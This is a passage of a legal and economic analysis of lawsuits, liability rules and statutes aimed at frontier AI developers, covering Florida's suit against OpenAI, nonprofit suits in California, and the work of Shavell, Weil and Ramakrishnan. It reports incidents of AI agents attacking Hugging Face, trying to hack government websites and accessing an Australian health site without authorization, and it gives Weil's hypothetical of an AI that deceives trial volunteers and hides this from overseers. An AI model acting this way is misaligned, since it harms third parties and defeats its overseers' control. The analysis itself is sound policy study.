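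In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety, asked the same federal court in Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. OpenAI argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. Hunt replied in his Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he did not trust either of them to regulate it.

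In September 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* for lack of standing, without ruling on the merits, but let Hunt try again on most of his claims. She italicized "could", "may" and "might" throughout his complaint to show that he was describing possibilities. She found that the harms he feared would affect everyone in Hawaii and that his expertise did not give him a personal stake. She added that an order against OpenAI would not solve the problem while other companies kept selling comparable systems.

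Hunt had compared himself to Massachusetts, which won standing in a 2007 case over greenhouse gases even though winning the case would only slightly slow global warming. The judge answered that Congress had given Massachusetts a right to bring such a challenge, and that people with such a right need not meet all the usual requirements for standing. No federal law gives anyone a comparable right to challenge the release of an AI model.

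### Florida's request to halt new models

State attorneys general have a much better claim to sue. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in rural Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) states that it brings no federal claims and cites federal law only as a guide to what is unfair or deceptive.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway. It argued that the complaint's references to a federal law on children's privacy raised a federal question, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). A federal judge returned the case to state court, Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) on September 14. After three and a half months, only the question of which court would hear the case had been settled.

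Florida filed its motion for a temporary injunction two weeks later. The state asks the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT. It also wants limits on the chatbot's first-person language and on its attempts to prolong conversations, Stan reported. The motion gives prominence to the attack on Hugging Face. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) lists other incidents cited in the motion, including attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. The motion also relies on news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by models. Most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

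Florida's most unusual argument in the motion is that the defendants have publicly endorsed such an order and have asked the government to "tie them to the mast". Attorney General James Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company wanted policies for the whole industry. The two positions are compatible, since a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to be the only one that has to. As of mid-November, the court had not ruled on the motion.

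### Why OpenAI had already paused

OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models before Florida filed its motion, and no court had ordered the pause. Walker and Lotz report that the company planned to resume only when additional safeguards and "alignment improvements" were in place.

Those conditions suggest that the agents' behavior was the main reason. A company that keeps losing control of its agents has good reason to stop training more powerful ones, even if nobody sues. Legal pressure may also have contributed, since Florida's lawsuit was almost four months old and other attorneys general had already objected to OpenAI's tests.

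The pause makes Florida's motion harder to win. OpenAI can argue that nobody needs an emergency order against something it has already stopped. Florida can reply that courts do not usually drop a case because a defendant has stopped for now, and that OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. A judge wary of a broad ban could turn OpenAI's own conditions into an order and have an outside expert decide whether the company has met them. OpenAI could not easily argue that such an order would harm it.

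### Four nonprofits against five companies

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The nonprofits allege that the companies' most advanced systems are spreading bioweapons and cyberattacks.

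The nonprofits rely on public nuisance and on California's unfair competition law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The ban on unfair practices is attractive to plaintiffs challenging a new technology, because a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness, which is close to the question the nonprofits want a judge to answer.

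The suit also cites warnings by the company's leaders that AI could threaten humanity. A court can normally admit such statements as evidence against the company, and they would make it hard for the company to claim that nobody foresaw the danger. They are weaker evidence that any particular model is about to cause a disaster. Citing them in lawsuits could also discourage executives from giving such warnings.

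### Whether the plaintiffs have the right to sue

Both cases are in state courts, which do not have to follow the federal standing rules that defeated Hunt. Florida should have little trouble with standing, because its consumer protection law lets the attorney general seek a court order against anyone who is violating the law or is likely to.

The nonprofits have a harder task, because a private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. Their best precedent is a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy. The nonprofits can argue that their staff have likewise had to drop other work to deal with dangerous AI. The companies can reply that campaigning about technology is already these groups' normal work.

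A private plaintiff bringing the nuisance claim in California must show an injury different from everyone else's. That requirement fits poorly with a lawsuit about human extinction, which would affect everyone in the same way. A city or the state could bring the same claim without showing such an injury.

Suing five companies at once reduces the problem Hunt had, since an order would cover most of the leading American developers, though not the Chinese ones.

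### Whether the plaintiffs would probably win

The requests in Florida's motion vary widely in strength. If OpenAI has told parents that ChatGPT is safer than the company knows it to be, a judge can order it to stop saying so. The request about children's data is also conventional. The request about new models is weaker because a halt to development is an odd remedy for misleading advertising. The eight later state suits share this weakness.

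OpenAI has another good objection, which is that Florida's complaint, filed the month before the attack on Hugging Face, is mainly about how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT and what the chatbot did to users. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect people from the wrongs alleged in the lawsuit, so Florida may have to amend its complaint before it can cite the danger from runaway agents as grounds for one. Florida can fairly reply that a public nuisance claim covers continuing dangers, including ones that have become clearer since June.

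The five companies' best argument in California is that the nonprofits want a judge to make policy. California courts can decline to apply the unfair competition law when a case would require them to settle complex economic questions that belong to the legislature. In 2025 the legislature also passed a law on frontier AI, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require them to get permission to train a model. The nonprofits can reply that lawmakers don't approve of a danger by requiring companies to report it. A judge will probably find the companies' argument more convincing, because a ban on all new models is much broader than anything the legislature has adopted.

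### Whether irreparable harm is likely

In federal court the plaintiffs would have to make "a clear showing" that irreparable harm was likely, according to a filing from another suit against OpenAI (Docket Alarm, 2025). The state courts are more flexible. California judges weigh the strength of the case against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. That resembles the approach Justice Ginsburg wanted in the Navy sonar case, and it gives more weight to a small chance of enormous harm. But no amount of harm is enough if the plaintiff has no real chance of winning. Florida courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce its own laws, which would help the state most with its claims about advertising and children.

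Both sets of plaintiffs can argue that the harm would be irreparable, because damages cannot undo a death and nobody can recall a stolen model or instructions for making a weapon. The defendants' best answer is that very little of the predicted harm has happened, despite a large number of incidents. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence of poor control, but it does not by itself show that the next model will kill people.

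OpenAI can also ask why Florida sued and then waited 119 days to ask the court for urgent help. The state has a fair excuse for most of that delay, because OpenAI had moved the case to another court and some of the worst incidents were recent.

### The public interest and the price of a mistake

The companies can point to the many people who use their models for work, study and medical questions. An order that stopped only new models would leave those people with the current ones, so the loss would be future improvements, including better safeguards and perhaps new treatments for disease. The companies can also argue that American restraint would let Chinese developers catch up. The plaintiffs can answer that a delay of some months is a small loss if the danger is even partly real, and that rushing to stay ahead of a rival adds to the danger. *Heckler* supports them to some extent, since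 potato farmers survived a three-year delay.

The bond requirement may matter as much as these arguments. A California judge who grants a preliminary injunction must normally make the plaintiff post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Even a week's delay could cost companies of this size more than the four nonprofits own. Governments are generally exempt from the requirement, which is another reason an attorney general is the more plausible plaintiff.

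### Free speech

The companies will probably argue that a model's answers are speech and that an order against new models would block that speech in advance. American courts are especially hostile to such orders. The plaintiffs can reply that training a model is an industrial process, and that an order requiring tests first does not depend on what the model will say. They have the better argument on training, but their argument is much weaker for Florida's request to limit first-person language, because granting it would have a judge decide which words a chatbot may use.

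In March 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He had little way to estimate how likely that was, so he based his decision on the size of the possible harm. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An order against one AI developer could fail in the same way if another company released a model with the same abilities.

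### How far a state judge's order would reach

A Florida judge can give orders to OpenAI because the company does a great deal of business in Florida, where the state says ChatGPT has millions of users. But OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and the Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. OpenAI can argue that a judge in Highlands County should not supervise research in California.

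Florida would have a stronger case if it asked only for a ban on offering untested new models to Floridians. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farms were outside California. A sales ban would give OpenAI a reason to test its models before releasing them anywhere, but OpenAI could instead keep offering Floridians an older version. The ban also would not cover experimental agents, which can attack a website in any state before OpenAI offers them to anyone.

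The nonprofits chose a better place to sue. Four of the five companies are headquartered in California, so a California judge would be regulating local businesses. An order would still have national effects, and the companies would certainly ask a higher court to suspend it while they appealed.

Florida has a reasonable chance of winning limits on what OpenAI tells the public and how it treats children. Neither Florida nor the nonprofits are likely to win a general halt to new models on the evidence they have now. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside tests before OpenAI gives an experimental agent access to the internet, would be easier to defend because it responds to something that has already gone wrong.

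### A lawsuit against slowing down

Courts can also make it harder for companies to slow AI development. On September 18, 2026, ten days before Florida's motion, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported.

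The subscribers' antitrust claim looks weak on the public evidence. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, but executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. The law also allows companies to jointly ask the government for rules that would slow them all down. The subscribers would need evidence of an actual agreement, and a judge could dismiss the case before discovery if they have none.

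A real agreement to pause would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers said that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A court might reject the same defense from two developers that privately agreed to delay their next models for six months. The subscribers may also find it easier to show standing than Hunt did, since they have paid for a product that they say is worse than it should be.

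Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk to each other about safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such a waiver in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share test results but would give them little protection if they agreed to stop training.

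A court order would protect them better, because a company that obeys a judge is not conspiring with its rivals. This gives OpenAI one reason to consider Uthmeier's invitation. If it wants a pause but fears being sued for arranging one with its competitors, it could accept an order in Florida and urge other states to seek the same terms from other companies.

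## Whether courts must arrive too late: the arguments from legal and economic theory

Florida and the four nonprofits want a judge to act before frontier AI causes a catastrophe. Some people who fear the same catastrophe think courts are the wrong place to look for help, whatever happens in those two cases. Their argument has four premises:

1. Courts act only after someone has suffered harm.
2. They take years to finish a case.
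3. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months.
4. The worst harms that an AI model could cause are irreversible.

If all four are true, courts will act too late in the cases that matter most.

### How far the premises hold

Most AI lawsuits so far have followed a harm, but courts do not always have to wait for one. Judge Sirica stopped the potato trial before anyone had sprayed a plant, because federal law required a study that the agency had not done. Hunt lost in Hawaii partly because no law gave him a comparable right. A judge's ability to act early therefore depends largely on whether a legislature has created a duty that a company can break before anyone gets hurt. A court can also act after a small harm and before a large one. For example, the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, gave California concrete grounds to sue.

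Hard cases take years, though a first order can come much sooner. Judge Lin protected Anthropic in 17 days and Judge Kahn kept a ChatGPT account locked within days, but both could do so by preserving or restoring an existing situation. Nobody has yet won an order that quickly against the development of a model. A slow court can still prevent harm if companies expect to pay in the end, because a developer deciding whether to test a model for another month may consider a judgment five years away.

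Rapid model releases mainly weaken rulings about one model's faults. An order about how a company tests its models, like the draft for Larkfield, would apply to the next models the company trained.

The argument from irreversible harm is the hardest to answer. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that a catastrophic AI harm crossing national borders would exceed any single country's ability to remedy it. A single death is also irreversible for the family, but courts can still make the company pay damages. They could do little after a disaster that bankrupted the developer or stopped the legal system from working.

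The pessimists are right that courts would act too late if a catastrophe came without warning and no one had breached a legal duty beforehand. For other harms, a lot depends on whether developers expect to pay enough to change their behavior, and on whether judges have legal grounds to act before the harm occurs.

### What delay does to the ruling itself

Wilf-Townsend argues that delay tilts rulings toward the developers because they invest so much money while the cases wait. He cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. Some stalled over which court should hear them, some waited for more evidence, and others kept gaining new parties and issues. Meanwhile, if the amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 were a country's economic output, it would rank 25th in the world, between Sweden and Argentina.

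A judge who ruled that training on freely available text was illegal would put much of that investment at risk. Most of the important legal questions could plausibly go either way, so Wilf-Townsend expects judges to choose the less disruptive answer. He also expects the Supreme Court to avoid AI cases for as long as it can.

Judge Alsup's ruling fits this prediction, since he exposed Anthropic to enormous damages for piracy while allowing the training. But he may have allowed the training simply because he thought it was fair use. The Google search case is a better test. Judge Mehta found that Google had broken the law even though many companies had come to depend on its payments, but he declined to ban those payments, partly because a ban would harm the companies receiving them. Delay may therefore weaken remedies more than it changes findings of fault, which is a reason to ask for an order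 before a model's release, when few people depend on it.

Delay can also hurt developers. Wilf-Townsend points out that health care companies may avoid useful AI tools because nobody knows who would pay for a mistake. Anthropic would also have suffered for years if Lin had refused its request and the case had moved at the usual pace.

He recommends that lawmakers stop relying on private lawsuits to establish the basic rules. Agencies could write and enforce rules, statutes could state clearly when a company is liable and when it is protected from liability, and independent auditors could check compliance. He also wants faster court procedures and judges who are more willing to decide on incomplete facts.

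Deciding sooner would be risky in some safety cases. The New York Times and the other publishers learned about OpenAI's 78 million prepared chats more than two years into their lawsuit, so a judge ruling in the first year would not have known about them. But judges could settle purely legal questions much earlier, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, which they can decide without millions of chat logs.

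### When the prospect of paying is enough

Economists were studying whether the threat of a lawsuit makes people careful long before anyone sued over a chatbot. A society can control a danger through liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards, or through regulation, which sets rules beforehand. According to the economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the better choice depends on four conditions:

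- who knows more about the risk, the people creating it or the authorities;
- whether those people could pay for all the harm they might do;
- how likely they are to face a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combined ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit in a formula. Someone who causes harm can expect to pay

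*q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance of having to pay, *h* is the harm, and *y* is what the person owns. The "min" means the smaller of the two amounts, since nobody can pay more than they have.

Suppose an AI model does $100 billion of harm. A court could take at most $20 billion from the developer, and there is a 50% chance that it will hold the developer liable. The developer's expected payment is $10 billion, a tenth of the harm.

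Suppose that $200 million of extra testing would cut the chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The tests would prevent an expected $500 million of harm, so they are worth doing. But they would save the developer only 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, so it has no financial reason to run them. Making liability certain would raise the saving to $100 million, which is still too little. If the developer could pay the full $100 billion, even a 50% chance of liability would make the tests worthwhile, because they would save it $250 million. In this example, the size of the developer's assets matters more than the chance that a court holds it liable.

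Frontier developers differ greatly in their ability to pay damages. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024. A younger company may have a high valuation, but most of that value could disappear after a disaster.

Shavell's other conditions only partly favor liability for AI. Developers know much more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. But OpenAI learned about its agents' attack from the victim, so developers may know less about rare dangers than one would expect. The chance of a lawsuit also depends on the kind of harm. A grieving family can often read the chatbot conversations, while the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never learn that a model helped cause it.

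Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because a regulator has to supervise everyone while a court hears only the cases that people bring. That advantage is small when there are only a few companies to supervise and a single copyright case can produce more than 2,000 filings.

In Shavell's model, using both regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability then gives the more dangerous companies a reason to do more than the standard requires. There are so few frontier developers that an agency could examine each one, so this weakness would matter less. In the model, liability also adds nothing to regulation if companies can pay for too little of the harm or are too unlikely to be sued. A catastrophe caused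 by AI could meet either condition.

### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks a different liability rule, strict liability, could solve much of this problem. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The law applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of using dynamite and keeping a tiger. He would treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

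Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that the reasonable care required by negligence law is not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe. Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for the harm it caused however careful it had been, which would give it a reason to search for better safety methods. Judges and juries would also not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a technical field.

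But strict liability cannot make a bankrupt company pay. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, when a developer causes a smaller harm that suggests a catastrophe was possible. These damages would charge the developer for the risk of that catastrophe.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug badly injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using this system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The damages would be:

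- $10 million for the actual injuries;
- 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion for the risk of catastrophe, or $20 million for each plaintiff.

Weil acknowledges that existing law makes such an award very difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the actual loss. The award in his example is 200 times larger. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the loss would satisfy the Constitution.

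The Court had accepted a ratio of 526 to 1 in 1993 because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. But in 2007 it said that a court may consider the harm the plaintiff might have suffered, but may not punish a defendant directly for harming other people. Most of the people who would die in Weil's catastrophe are not the plaintiffs. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it cannot remove this constitutional limit. It might do better to make the $2 billion a fine payable to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

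The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put the risk at 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate risks, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed. He is right that a jury has better evidence, but a regulator doesn't have to put a dollar value on the end of the world to require a safety test.

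Another problem is that the $2 billion award makes the developer bear the full risk only if a smaller failure is certain to happen first and lead to a successful lawsuit. If the chance of that is 10%, the developer expects to pay only $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference, and then the company might again be unable to pay.

Weil accepts that his plan works badly if small failures that warn of large ones are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small failures do nothing to prevent large ones. He also accepts that lawsuits cannot deal with foreign developers beyond a court's reach, or with a company whose published model makes its rivals hurry.

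His proposal for compulsory insurance is a more promising way to act early. A developer would need enough insurance to cover the dangers its model might pose. If no insurer would sell it an affordable policy and its investors would not provide the money instead, it could not release the model. A judge could enforce that rule before anyone was hurt, because a missing policy is easy to prove. But insurers might refuse to cover a catastrophe at any price, and the requirement would then work as a ban.

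The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It warns that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer could cover. This is a good reason to want companies to be careful, but it also means victims might receive very little under the bill.

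### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence against proposals like Weil's, partly because a powerful model can also benefit people who never pay for it. Releasing a model that finds security flaws may help some criminals but help many more people protect their computers. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attacks and gets no credit for those benefits, whereas a jury in a negligence case can weigh both.

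Weil would reward the benefits with subsidies. That could work in principle, but a legislature would have to identify the useful models and pay the right amounts.

They also disagree about whether releasing a model can itself be negligent. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that negligence law fails when no precaution could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a product can be careless if the danger that remains after precautions is too great. He cites a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He found no AI developer that had argued in court that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan's argument is more persuasive,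 though a jury would still have to decide how much danger is too much.

**The malfunction doctrine.** Ramakrishnan proposes that some kinds of model behavior should be enough on their own to get a negligence case to a jury. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself, the jury could infer that the company had been careless without hearing from an expert or seeing an internal email. A stronger version would require the company to prove it had been careful. Either way, the teenager's family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

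Courts already allow a similar inference in ordinary accidents. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless. For AI, judges could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety.

The doctrine could help people who cannot afford to litigate as the New York Times has, or who cannot find an expert independent of the AI companies. It would also cover experimental agents. Product liability is a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had not sold the agents involved to anyone, but carelessness during a test can still be negligence.

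Negligence law generally gives no remedy to a customer who has only lost money, so someone defrauded by a developer's AI sales agent might have no claim. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what the law already forbids people to do.

**When the company cannot pay.** Ramakrishnan argues that when a disaster would bankrupt a developer, negligence gives it a better incentive than strict liability, because under negligence a careful company might avoid paying. His example is a developer worth $5 billion whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The table shows the total cost of each safety program, calculated from his figures, to society and to a developer sure to be held liable.

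| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Price plus society's expected loss | Price plus developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive program. Under strict liability, the basic program is the cheapest choice for the developer. Under negligence, the advanced program becomes the cheapest choice if courts treat it as careful enough, because the developer then spends $50 million on it and no longer risks paying damages.

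But if courts require the comprehensive program, the developer has to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it would do better to choose the basic program and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy. A negligence rule therefore improves the outcome in this example, but it does not get the developer to take the best precautions, and a stricter court could make the outcome worse. Managers who fear for their reputations might still choose the safer program.

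Ramakrishnan concedes that no liability rule can solve two problems. First, the fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs discourages testing, as it did in Idaho. This is especially worrying for frontier AI, since the public relies on developers to discover most of the risks. Second, a company that already faces a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

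He suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that cause harm and have failed to look for it, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. Directors could also have to pay personally after some catastrophes. These measures would make ignorance more expensive, but he doubts they would be enough. In 2024 he wrote that rules set in advance might be premature, and that tort law was a better way to regulate AI. He now says such rules are urgently needed because dangerous capabilities have begun to appear.

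### Three statutes that courts can enforce

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all create duties that a company can breach before its model has hurt anyone, but they differ greatly in what happens after a breach.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | What can happen before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general; safety employees can sue over retaliation | $1 million per violation | Penalties for missing or false disclosures and for breaking the company's own safety plan |
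| New York's RAISE Act | The attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Penalties for missing reports and false statements |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | The European Commission, subject to review by EU courts | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

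SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The safety plans it requires must cover catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A company that ignores its plan breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. A judge could compare the plan with what the company did, much as the Arkansas judge compared a public notice with the formula the state adopted.

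SB 53's weakness is that each company writes its own plan. The $1 million penalty is also tiny, since a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that amount about every 26 minutes. The law does not itself provide for an order delaying a dangerous model, but the attorney general could probably seek one under California's unfair competition law, which the four nonprofits are also using. Members of the public cannot sue for the penalties, but employees who work on safety can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a serious danger, and can ask for urgent protection.

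The plans could also matter in private lawsuits. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary safety standards already carry some legal force, because American judges use them to decide what reasonable care requires. Following common practice is not always a defense. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio, even though most tugboats lacked one. The court's reason was that a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A family suing one developer could likewise point to an inexpensive precaution in another developer's plan.

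New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely resembles California's SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have given judges a direct reason to stop a release, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor. New York's attorney general can still use a general power to seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law.

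The EU AI Act is much stronger. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Companies must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply. The maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

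European courts would mostly review the Commission's decisions, so they do not have to wait for an injured person to sue. EU law also lets approved consumer groups ask national courts to stop violations of the AI Act that may harm consumers, and the groups do not have to prove that anyone has lost money. Whether the groups can use this power against the developer of a general-purpose model is untested. The EU offers less help with compensation than it once planned, because it abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

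### Whether federal law will displace the state rules

SB 53 and the RAISE Act could lose much of their force through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) warned in *The Case for AI Liability* that this would remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

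President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed each federal attempt since then. It contends that no president or agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. An agency sometimes can, but only with power from Congress.

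The most detailed proposal came from two House members, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

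Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, which Congress can also override, so the wording of any federal law will matter a great deal for lawsuits like the Raines'. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many injury claims against its maker. A year later it let a patient sue over a drug warning label that a federal agency had approved. A ban on state laws about "AI development" might block a state's request to halt the training of new models but leave the Raines' claims alone, since they concern a product their son used.

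Giving up the state laws for three years could still be a reasonable trade if the audits were rigorous and a federal agency could ask a judge to delay the release of a model that failed one. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act clearly gives a state that power. If the federal agency lacked it, the country would have exchanged weak state rules for audit reports, and developers would release several more generations of models before the three years ended.
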